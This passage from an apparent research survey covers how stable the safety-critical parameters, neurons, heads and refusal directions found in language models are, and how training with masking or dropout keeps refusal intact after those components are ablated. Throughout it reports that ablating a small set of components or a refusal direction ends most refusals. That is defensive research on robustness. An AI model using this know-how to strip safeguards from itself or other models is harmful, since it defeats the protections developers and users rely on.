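Every search in the previous section began with a particular collection of harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested how much the results of such searches depend on which collection is used. They argue that a "safety region", their term for a set of safety-critical parameters, should meet three conditions: changing it should change how safely the model behaves, changing it should not affect the model's other abilities, and every *identification dataset* (the prompts used to find the set) should lead to the same set. Most earlier work had checked only the first two.

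### Four methods and ten datasets

The four methods they examined look for different kinds of component. One scores individual weights, using either the gradient score described earlier, known as SNIP, or Wanda, which estimates how much each weight affects its layer's output. Another looks for neurons, here rows or columns of a weight matrix, that consistently have a large effect on the model's internal state across harmful requests. A third fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, then selects the largest 20 per cent of the add-on weights. The last looks for a block of consecutive layers.

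For the methods that select weights or neurons, Li and colleagues assembled ten datasets of equal size, with between 128 and 2,000 requests each. One came from the source the method's inventors used, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection. They ran each method on all ten datasets and calculated the intersection over union of the ten resulting sets. They then removed the components that the same method selected for ordinary instructions and recalculated the overlap.

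| Method | Overlap of ten sets | Overlap without components for ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, SNIP score | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, Wanda score | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| LoRA weights, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The first three rows each cover four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

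The ten fine-tuned versions of Mistral could work the same way even though their overlap is near zero. A LoRA update is the product of two matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the largest entries in those matrices can be in different positions even when the updates have the same effect. This is only a possible explanation, because the same method gave an overlap of about 0.4 in the other two models.

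The layer method has two stages, and only the first gave stable results. It compares the model's internal states for different requests to find the depth at which harmful and harmless requests start to differ. That depth was about the same for all ten datasets. The second stage finds the exact edges of the block by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

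The original code for counting these refusals was unavailable, so Li and colleagues used a judge model that agreed closely with human labels. They could not reproduce the published counts, and the edge of the block moved when they changed the dataset. In Llama-2, some datasets produced several peaks instead of the single peak expected under the method.

### Why ten sets overlap less than two

The number of sets being compared has a large effect on these scores. Suppose every search finds the same 60 components and adds 40 that no other search finds. Two sets then overlap by 60/140, or 0.43, while ten sets overlap by 60/460, or 0.13. The searches are equally reliable in both cases. In general, if a share *s* of each set is common to all *n* sets and the rest is unique to one set, then

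overlap = s / (s + n(1 − s)).

When the SNIP score selected 1 per cent of the weights in Llama-2-7b-chat, the ten sets overlapped by 0.29. By this formula, about 80 per cent of each set was common to all ten, and any two sets would overlap by 0.67. In practice, some weights probably appear in several sets but not all. Depending on how often that happens, the average overlap between pairs could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.86.

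A single unusual dataset can also lower the overlap score. Nine of the ten datasets are samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the tenth comes from the inventors of the neuron method. Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time for that method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out the neurons for ordinary instructions. The overlap fell by 3.3 per cent when the last dataset added was a PKU-SafeRLHF sample and by 23.7 per cent when it was the inventors' dataset.

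However, the unusual dataset explains only part of the disagreement. The final overlap was 0.19, so the overlap among the nine similar datasets alone must have been about 0.25. Their average meanings were almost identical according to a text-embedding model, so much of the disagreement arises even between samples of the same kind of request.

The formula also helps explain why overlap falls when researchers remove the components that serve ordinary instructions. In the example with 60 shared components, suppose that 40 of them serve ordinary instructions and that none of the unique ones do. Removing those 40 lowers the ten-set overlap from 0.13 to 20/420, or 0.05. The measured falls therefore suggest that the searches agree more on components the model needs for any request than on components specific to safety.

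A developer could still freeze all the sets during fine-tuning, even though they overlap little. Ten sets that each hold 1 per cent of a model's weights and overlap by 0.29 would together hold at most 2.8 per cent. Freezing them may not protect refusals, though, since Wei and colleagues froze far larger sets with little benefit.

### Chance, cut-offs and the choice of unit

Even the Mistral overlap is far above chance, since ten random sets that each held 20 per cent of the weights would overlap by about 0.0000001. But random sets are a weak baseline. A weight's size is part of its SNIP score and is the same for every dataset, so large weights are more likely to be selected whatever the prompts are about. A stricter baseline would be the overlap between sets found with different collections of harmless requests. If that overlap were just as high, the agreement between the safety sets would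 be little evidence of anything specific to safety.

The cut-off matters too, since larger sets tend to overlap more. In Llama-2-7b-chat, selecting 9 per cent of the weights instead of 1 per cent raised the ten-set overlap from 0.29 to 0.42 with SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.72 with Wanda. Cut-offs can also exaggerate disagreement. If a search keeps the top 100 components, a component ranked 100th with one dataset and 101st with another counts as a full disagreement, although its importance has hardly changed.

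Overlap scores for different units are not comparable either. Two searches can select different weights within the same neuron, or different neurons within the same layer, so that their overlap is zero at the finer level and complete at the coarser one. An overlap of 0.4 between sets of individual weights may therefore be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than an overlap of 0.6 between sets of neurons. This may also be why the layer method found a stable depth but no stable boundary.

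### Does the type of harm matter?

Li and colleagues also built datasets that each contained one type of harm, such as cybercrime or human trafficking, and tested whether datasets with similar meanings led to similar sets. They used five types of harm for the weight scores and twelve for the neuron method. The correlation between dataset similarity and set similarity was 0.51 to 0.77 for the weight scores but only 0.12 to 0.28 for the neuron method.

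The stronger correlations are based on only ten pairs, formed from five datasets. Those for the SNIP score in Llama-2-7b-chat could easily have arisen by chance. The results are still a reason not to assume that a set identified with requests about one type of harm covers the others.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, although they compared directions instead of sets of weights. They studied eleven categories of refusal. Some involve harmful content, such as hate speech, and others involve incomplete questions or tasks the model cannot perform. They computed a refusal direction for each category by subtracting the model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average state on requests it should decline.

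Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions from different samples within a category had an average similarity of 0.96 or more. Across categories, the similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma-2-9B-it, though it reached 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes and was close to zero for some other pairs. Sampling noise is much too small to explain the differences between categories, so the model seems to represent them differently.

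### Studies that find high overlap

Some studies report much more stable sets. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a model safer by training only its safety-related neurons. It finds these neurons by training a linear probe on neuron activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then keeping the neurons with unusually large positive weights in the probe.

Across ten models, two sets found with different random seeds overlapped by 0.768 on average (range 0.633 to 0.905). Two sets found with different collections of harmful prompts overlapped by 0.902 (range 0.839 to 0.949).

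These figures look far better than Li and colleagues' results, but each compares only two sets. If the unshared neurons were unique to each set, ten sets with the same reliability would overlap by about 0.40 and 0.65, within the range Li and colleagues found before they removed components for ordinary instructions. The comparison between datasets was also an easy test, because it used only two harmful collections and paired both with the same harmless prompts.

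Changing the seed altered the sets more than changing the prompts did, probably because the comparison between datasets kept the seed fixed. If so, changing both would lower the overlap further. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to redundant neurons and to neurons close to the cut-off. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe can use either, and the seed may determine which one it uses.

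The neurons close to the cut-off may not matter much for training. With the default cut-off, training the selected neurons lowered the average attack success rate from 44.5 to 1.1 per cent. A looser cut-off gave 0.5 per cent and a stricter one 3.7 per cent, so sets of different sizes worked almost equally well. But only ablation can test whether the original model needs a neuron in order to refuse, because a neuron can help to identify harmful prompts, or be trained to produce refusals, without being necessary for refusal.

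Joad and colleagues also found high overlap when they compared sparse-autoencoder features across their eleven categories. In each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B-it, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of these features, whereas two random lists would share about 61. The shared counts correspond to a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 to 0.96.

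The paper also reports that between 878 and 893 features per layer appear in all eleven lists. This cannot be right, because in every layer some pairs of categories share fewer than 800. The pairwise counts probably also overstate how much refusal machinery the categories share. Most categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that is rarely active on those prompts is more likely to make each list. The lists are also very long. When Joad and colleagues used features to steer the model towards refusing, about ten worked best, and longer lists added noisy ones.

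The high overlap between features is consistent with the low similarity between directions, because two categories can use many of the same features in different proportions. An overlap score depends only on which features are on each list.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Research on ordinary language tasks has explained more about why repeated searches disagree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that a circuit is an estimate calculated from a sample of prompts, so it should come with a measure of uncertainty. They studied name completion, the choice between singular and plural verbs, and the task with years described earlier. Their circuits, like Chen and colleagues', consist of edges.

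The first experiments used exact interventions in GPT-2 small, which measure each edge's effect on each prompt without approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect, so part of the variation reflects real differences in how much the edge matters from prompt to prompt. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

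Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 per cent of an edge's average effect if the standard deviation is half that average, and 10 per cent if the two are equal. Errors of this size can still change the circuit, because many edges can have scores within a few per cent of the cut-off, and each of them can enter or leave when the prompts change.

Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits repeatedly, using gradient methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. When they drew 100 new samples, with replacement, from the same set of prompts, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The average was 0.790 when they generated new datasets for the same task and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for the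 verb task.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one version of Llama-3.2-1B, two circuits for the task with years overlapped by only 0.086. The circuits were tiny, with 10 and 28 edges, and this overlap means they shared three edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would have been only 10/28, or 0.36.

Although the two circuits shared so little, they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with answers that differed from the full model's on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts. We would expect this if several different circuits can explain the same behaviour, but neither circuit was especially accurate.

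Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets overlap by more than 0.8 on average. They note that instability alone does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, because noise could also cause it.

### Better scores and separate templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to separate these explanations. They first improved on the usual score, integrated gradients, which here takes *K* small steps from a corrupted prompt to a clean one:

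usual score = (total change in activation / K) × sum of the gradients at each step.

This treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Their method instead multiplies each gradient by the change that actually occurs at that step:

new score = sum of (gradient at each step × change in activation at that step).

Suppose an activation does not change in the first of two steps and rises by 1 in the second, and the gradients in those steps are 4 and 1. The usual score is ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5, while the new score is 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The gradient of 4 adds nothing to the new score because the activation did not change in that step.

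To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit in each. Circuits found with the new score generally overlapped more than, or about as much as, those found with the usual score. So some of the instability Méloux and colleagues found was estimation error, which better methods can reduce.

The circuit found can also depend on the prompt's sentence template. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the verb task in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Noise cannot easily explain this, because it should have reduced the overlap within each group as well. Templates also affected the circuits on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

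A dataset that mixes templates can therefore produce an average circuit that describes none of them well, and changing the mixture can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. They also tested whether training a model with few non-zero weights would force it to use one circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the model may have been reusing components for several purposes.

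Collections of harmful requests vary far more than these templates, mixing topics, lengths and styles, from direct questions to elaborate role-play. Low overlap between safety sets could therefore reflect real differences in how a model handles the requests.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports higher stability, with overlaps above 0.95, but for image-recognition models. It is not yet known whether the same approach would find equally stable sets for refusal in a language model.

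### Telling the causes apart

The disagreement between safety sets could come from noisy searches, from the model using different mechanisms for different requests, or from several minimal sets being equally valid, as in the toy model where removing either of two separate pairs broke the behaviour. Overlap scores alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

A better test would compare the effects of ablating the sets. Researchers would split each of two datasets in half and use the first half of each to find a set. They would then ablate each set and measure refusals on the second halves of both datasets.

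| Cause of disagreement | Searches with more prompts | Effect of A's set on B's prompts | Effect of ablating only the shared components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Sets become more alike | Breaks refusal about as well as B's own set | Breaks refusal if the searches agree on the essential components |
| Different mechanisms | A's and B's sets remain different | Weak, although the set works on A | Weak on at least one dataset |
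| Several valid sets | Sets can still differ when the order of the search changes | Breaks refusal about as well as B's own set | Can be weak on both datasets |

The second half of A is an essential control, because if A's set fails on new prompts from A, its failure on B is not evidence of different mechanisms. Ablating random sets of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from general damage, and a judge would need to check that the replies are coherent. Several causes may operate at once, so researchers should repeat the test with larger datasets and different search orders.

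Li and colleagues measured overlap but did not ablate one dataset's set on another's prompts. They recommend further work on how overlap relates to safety in practice, and suggest that compensation by other neurons might be one reason no stable region appears. Wu and colleagues describe a single test of transfer on the verb task. They took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and applied the same intervention to another prompt, where the model then favoured singular verbs.

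The closest evidence on refusal comes from Joad and colleagues' ablations of directions. In Gemma-2-9B-it, they erased a direction derived from safety-related refusals and tested the model on requests it had always refused. Between 0 and 15 per cent of refusals remained in the seven categories concerned with harmful or sensitive content, compared with 34 to 45 per cent in the four categories covering incomplete questions or impossible tasks. This supports the idea that the model uses partly different mechanisms for the two groups, but a common one for many types of harm.

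In another experiment, which is harder to interpret, they erased the direction for one category at a time. No direction ended more than 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals on a test set that covered all eleven categories. They take this as evidence that the directions transfer poorly. But the direction for hate speech ended only one of 227 refusals, so it must have failed almost completely on hate speech too. Its failure in the other categories therefore does not show that they use a different mechanism.

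They also built directions from small samples that mixed all eleven categories. Erasing these directions ended an average of 35 per cent of refusals in Qwen-7B-Chat, 38 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 46 per cent in Gemma across five random samples. (The 70 to 87 per cent in the paper's summary table matches each model's best result from any way of choosing prompts.) In Qwen, the result ranged from 17 to 64 per cent depending on which prompts were sampled. A single sample could therefore have suggested either that the categories share a mechanism or that they do not.

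## Do the sets carry over between models?

A developer who has found a safety-critical set in one model would like to reuse it in the next. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the two models are related. They may share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights, they may be fine-tuned from the same base model, or they may differ in family or size.

### Why a head's number means nothing after retraining

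Researchers label an attention head by its layer and its number within the layer, but the number is arbitrary. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's behaviour. The random starting weights help determine which head ends up with which job. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP layer.

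Intersection over union is therefore misleading for models with separate pretraining. Suppose a safety set has one head in each of ten layers, with twelve heads per layer. If a second model has exactly the same heads but in a random order within each layer, the two sets will share fewer than one label on average, and their intersection over union will be about 0.05.

Even the layer where a head appears can differ between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained with different seeds. These heads appeared at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but in different layers, so researchers must match heads across models by what they do rather than by layer.

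Fine-tuned versions of one base model are an exception. They start from the same weights, so a given label refers to the same original head in each.

### The same architecture, trained again

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers. They trained most configurations 50 times, and the two that match GPT-2 small in size 5 times, changing only the random seed between runs.

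They compared heads by their attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. For every head in one model, they used 100 prompts to find the most similar head in the same layer of another model. A head's *stability* is its cosine similarity to its best match, averaged over the other models.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened in deeper models. Allowing matches between different layers raised the scores slightly, but the same dip in the middle layers remained.

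Part of the dip may come from the measure. Heads within a layer resembled each other most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. When a head has many near-copies in its layer, it is easy to find a close match for it in another model, even if no head in that model has exactly the same function.

Bali and colleagues tested whether unstable heads matter by zero-ablating each head and recording the rise in prediction error. In deeper layers, ablating the less stable heads tended to raise the error more than ablating other heads in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, and ablating one head at a time can miss important heads that have backups.

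Longer prompts lowered stability, which could matter for safety research because elaborate jailbreaks are often much longer than the 50 tokens tested. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, also tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, although it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

Replacing the common optimiser Adam with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, clearly raised stability in the deeper models and barely changed their prediction error. A developer might therefore be able to make heads more reproducible without making predictions much worse, though the largest model tested had only 124 million parameters.

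The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured the stream with a different score, which ignores rotations of the activations, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those for the heads. The result still suggests that the outputs of different heads can add up to a similar state.

Attention patterns do not show how many heads a behaviour depends on. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this number for name completion in ten 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seed. They ran each model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen group of heads with those heads' outputs from another prompt, where a different name was correct. They counted a group as sufficient if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

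Each of the ten models completed 91 to 99 per cent of the prompts correctly, but the size of the smallest sufficient group of heads varied. It was one head in two models, two heads in four models and three heads in three models. In the remaining model, no single head or pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient group found had five heads.

The best single head succeeded on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one model and only 23.6 per cent in another. A fixed threshold can exaggerate differences between models, but with a gap this large it is not the main reason they differ.

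The mechanism also moved during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. A set found at one stage of training may therefore be out of date later, even if the model behaves the same.

These groups are not minimal breaking sets. The swapped heads must outweigh the rest of the model, which still carries the original answer, whereas ablation only removes the heads' contribution. The two tests can therefore select groups of different sizes. The experiment also did not involve refusal.

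### Two versions of one base model

Zhou and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b-chat with Vicuna-7b, which shares its base model. They used the score from their group search to list the ten most important safety heads in each model, and found that the two lists overlapped considerably with either type of ablation. They show the overlap in a diagram and don't give an overlap score, but two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

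They take the overlap as evidence that pretraining shapes safety mechanisms. In a second experiment, they replaced the aligned model's attention weights with the base model's and left its other weights unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the aligned model, so most of the changes alignment training had made to the attention weights were unnecessary for safety.

The hybrid's MLP layers still had their alignment training, so this does not mean that pretraining alone is enough for a model to learn to refuse. The result fits Weng and colleagues' account, in which attention layers already carry information about harmfulness in base models, and chat training causes the MLP layers to produce refusals. The overlapping heads may also matter for processing any request, which would rank them highly in both models. Ranking the heads again with harmless requests would test this.

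Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared base models with their chat versions. In each model, they selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP activations that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons were concentrated in the late layers of both versions. Ablating them sharply reduced refusals in the chat models, but in the base models it mostly changed the content of replies.

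They conclude that alignment training gives an existing structure a new function. However, they show that the neurons are in similar layers, which does not establish that training reuses the same neurons. The base models also had low refusal rates before ablation, from 2 to 35 per cent, so there were few refusals for ablation to remove. Ablation did lower the highest rate, from 35 to 21 per cent.

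The closest test of repeated alignment training is *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024). They took 7-billion-parameter base models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, trained each to follow instructions, and then trained it for safety on pairs of better and worse replies. They scored each neuron by the typical size of the change in its activation between these two stages and kept the top 20,000, about 3 to 6 per cent of the total.

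When they repeated both stages with five random seeds, the sets overlapped by more than 95 per cent. This is stronger evidence of stability than the 0.768 that Behrouzi and colleagues reported, because their seeds changed only the probe that selected the neurons, not the model.

But the training method made high overlap likely. It kept the original weights fixed and learned only factors that multiply the neurons' activations. A neuron with large activations will tend to change a lot whatever the seed, so it may score highly each time.

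The sets are not specific to safety either. Training for helpfulness instead of harmlessness selected about 15,000 of the same neurons. If each set held 20,000, the shared neurons made up about 60% of the 25,000 distinct neurons across both sets.

It is also not known whether refusal depends on these neurons. The researchers copied the neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier version, which recovered over 90 per cent of the improvement in a safety score. Copying the activations of random neurons had no such effect. This shows that the set is enough to make a model safer, but testing whether the safety-trained model needs it would mean removing it from that model.

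### Different families and sizes

Models from different families have different numbers of layers and heads, so researchers compare positions by relative depth, where 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* located the five heads in each of three models that contributed most to a direction covering refusals of both harmful requests and questions the model cannot answer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, these heads were concentrated at depths of 0.80 or more. In Gemma-2-9B, they were spread between 0.12 and 0.60. The paper calls this "middle and late", but the range starts in the early layers and ends just past the middle.

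The researchers had given all three models the same extra refusal training, so that stage is unlikely to explain the difference, but earlier training or architecture might. Five heads per model is a small sample, though, and the researchers measured the ablations' effect along the refusal direction without checking whether the models stopped refusing.

The relationship between directions was more consistent across families. In each model, the researchers calculated one direction for harmful requests and another for unanswerable questions. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in every model, including two newer ones from the Qwen and Gemma families. Evidently, different arrangements of heads can produce a similar relationship between directions.

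He and colleagues got a comparable result when they looked for a refusal direction separately in each of five chat models. Before they removed it, between 65 and 91 per cent of each model's replies to harmful requests contained refusal phrases. Afterwards, at most 1.4 per cent did. The usual method failed in GPT-OSS-20B, so some models may not have such a direction.

A rule for selecting components can also work much better in one model than in another. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each of eight chat models refused before and after Herring and colleagues ablated 0.1 per cent of the MLP activations, using two identification datasets of different sizes.

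| Model | Larger identification dataset | Smaller identification dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% → 34% | 43% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% → 47% | 58% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 34% | 89% → 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% → 18% | 73% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% → 12% | 97% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% → 58% | 93% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% → 2% | 83% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% → 8% | 66% → 5% |

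With the larger dataset, the same rule left refusals at 2 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 58 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B. Size alone does not explain this, because refusals fell to 12 per cent in the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the smaller dataset, the gap between the 7B and 3B models shrank from 56 points to 21.

The identification dataset cannot explain the change in refusal rates before ablation, because the choice of neurons has no effect until someone ablates them. The paper attributes this change to the dataset too, but something else must have differed between the two sets of tests, perhaps the prompt format or how refusals were counted.

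These are also counts of refusal phrases, and the harmfulness of the replies changed much less. With the larger dataset, refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. Average scores on the StrongREJECT scale, which also judges whether a reply is useful to the person asking, rose by only 6 per cent for Llama and 31 per cent for Qwen. Many replies without a refusal phrase, especially from the Llama models, must have been evasive or of little use.

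Removing the same share of neurons from each model does not test them equally. The chosen 0.1 per cent may carry most of the refusal signal in one model and little of it in another, or the 3B model may have backup components or refuse by a wider margin.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have repeated alignment training with several seeds and compared the minimal sets of components whose removal ends refusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the training, but they ranked neurons by how much their activations changed and did not look for such sets.

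Such a study would have to separate differences between models from differences between searches. Even if every seed produced the arrangement in the earlier toy model, a search might return {A, B} in one model and {C, D} in another. Researchers would need to search each model several times and check whether sets from different models differ more than sets from repeated searches of the same model.

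Researchers should also ablate each model's set in the other models, with random sets as a control, as they would when comparing datasets. This is simple if the models share a base, because the component labels still correspond. If the models were pretrained separately, researchers would first have to match components by function. The middle layers, where Bali and colleagues found the least similar heads, would probably be the hardest to match.

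## Can training make refusal survive the loss of component groups?

Freezing a safety-critical set offers little protection if the next search finds a different one. Some researchers therefore train models to refuse while the set is missing. Most of their methods follow some version of this loop:

1. Search the model for the components that carry refusal now.
2. Switch them off whenever the model processes a harmful request.
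3. Train the impaired model to refuse. The missing components cannot help, so the rest of the model has to change.
4. Search again, because refusal now depends partly on other components, and repeat.

After training, the developer switches everything back on.

Unlike a masked neuron, a frozen neuron still contributes to every refusal during training, so training puts little pressure on the model to develop a substitute. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-7B by removing about 3,700 neurons linked to refusal and counting harmful answers to 313 requests. After the removal, the original model gave 279 harmful answers, a model trained with its safety neurons frozen gave 183, and a model trained with masking gave 9.

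Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the loop to refusal directions. In each of ten rounds, they find a new direction, then erase it and all the earlier ones during training. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, mask 5 per cent of the neurons in each layer and repeat the search every 200 training steps.

Xie and colleagues search only once, as do Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Mask2Shield*. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) in *Addition by Subtraction* also start from a single list, but they remove its neurons gradually, beginning with the most influential. They argue that removing all the neurons at once would leave too little safety behaviour to build on and would weaken the model's other abilities.

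Training only on refusals can teach a model to refuse everything, so these methods also train on harmless material. When Ying and colleagues left out the harmless material, refusal phrases appeared in 27 to 73 of 100 replies to maths problems, depending on the model, compared with none when they included it.

### Random dropout and targeted masking

Huang and colleagues use a simpler method, attention-head dropout, which switches off heads at random during training and needs no search. But it rarely removes a whole group of heads at once, as a targeted mask does every time. If refusal depends on ten heads and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being dropped at each training step, all ten will be missing in only one step in ten billion, so the model almost never has to refuse without them.

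Targeted masking has a different weakness. It leaves the rest of the model intact, so refusal can settle in another small set. Dropout discourages this, as Xie and colleagues show with a simple model in which each neuron adds an amount *c* to the margin for refusing. If dropout removes each neuron with probability *p* and scales up the rest to compensate, the average margin stays the same but varies from step to step:

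variance = p / (1 − p) × Σ c².

If three neurons contribute 4 each, the margin is 12 and the sum of squares is 48. If twelve neurons contribute 1 each, the margin is still 12, but the sum of squares is only 12, so the margin varies less under dropout. Under the usual training loss, a drop in the margin raises the loss more than an equal rise lowers it, so training with dropout tends to favour the second arrangement, which spreads refusal across more neurons. Xie and colleagues use both dropout and targeted masking, which forces the model to replace particular components.

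Ying and colleagues tested whether the choice of neurons matters by training with a random mask of the same size. They then searched each trained model for safety neurons, removed them, and measured attack success.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 70% | 38% | 72% |
| Random mask | 67% | 33% | 69% |
| Targeted mask | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Random masking barely helped, but dropout might still help because it keeps drawing new masks. Huang and colleagues report that models trained with head dropout withstand the removal of more heads, ranked by their refusal-direction score. But after many heads are removed, a low rate of harmful replies may again reflect incoherent text rather than refusal.

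### Results and costs

Each arrow in the table runs from a model without the method to one with it. For each model, the researchers separately chose which components to ablate.

| Study | Disabled in training | Model | Attack success, nothing ablated | Attack success after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong | Refusal directions | Llama-3-8B | 2.5% → 0% | 92.5% → 8.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, updated during training | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 83% → 2% |
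| Ying and colleagues | Neurons, chosen once | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5% → 1.9% | 89% → 11% |
| Xie and colleagues | Neurons, chosen once, plus dropout | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5% → 0% | 89% → 3% |

Other models also improved. After ablation, attack success was at most 14 per cent in Ying and colleagues' ten trained models and at most 12 per cent in Xie and colleagues' nine language models. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and report reductions of up to about 90 per cent for some attacks.

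These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the ablations differ. Ying et al. and Xie et al. both tested the original Gemma-7B by removing neurons chosen with the same two scores, but one team counted 210 successful attacks and the other 62.

The effect of training on ordinary ability varied by model. In Ying and colleagues' study, accuracy on maths problems fell from 33 to 26 per cent in Gemma-7B and from 90 to 88 per cent in Phi-4, while several Qwen and Llama scores rose. Gao and colleagues' models lost between 1 and 7 percentage points on the four tasks they were learning. Gao and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

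Coalson and Hong found almost no loss of general accuracy, but some models became more cautious. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, compliance fell from 72 to 46 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 100 to 76 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. It fell by 6 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and rose slightly in Qwen2.5-14B. The training data included other prompts from the same collection as these test requests, so the models may be even more cautious with unfamiliar requests.

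Over-refusal can make a method look more successful than it is. When Xie and colleagues masked 1,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, no attack succeeded after ablation, but the model answered only 32.5 per cent of harmless requests. With their chosen mask of 8,000 neurons, it answered all of them. In a separate over-refusal test, it refused 4.8 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 4.0 per cent before training. The model trained with this mask scored 62.6 per cent on a test of science questions, compared with 59.2 for the original model. The four other mask sizes all scored between 55 and 56, so the apparent lack of any loss in performance depends on one favourable setting.

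### Is the masking responsible?

Fine-tuning on refusals could make a model more robust even without masking. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning without a mask did not help enough, since attack success stayed between 38 and 72 per cent. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, however, most of the improvement did not require masking. Ordinary fine-tuning, masking alone and dropout alone each left between 21 and 38 successful attacks out of 313, compared with 279 for the original model and 9 for the full method.

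The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues used more than three times as many harmful requests as the other group, and a learning rate 20 times as high for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the two groups also used different optimisers and ran this comparison on different models.

Gao and colleagues found that masking alone was not enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success after neuron removal was 71 per cent with refusal training alone and 78 per cent with the mask added. It fell to 4 per cent only when training also penalised differences between the model's outputs with and without the masked neurons. No comparison combined this penalty with a random mask, so the penalty might work whichever neurons are masked.

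Their tests support repeating the search. When the set of neurons was chosen only once, attack success after neuron removal was 29 per cent. It was 26 per cent when the set was updated every 800 steps, 10 per cent when updated every 400, 4 per cent every 200 and 1 per cent every 100. This is consistent with refusal moving to new neurons during training. More frequent searches also lowered accuracy on the task, from 93 per cent with updates every 800 steps to 90 per cent with updates every 100.

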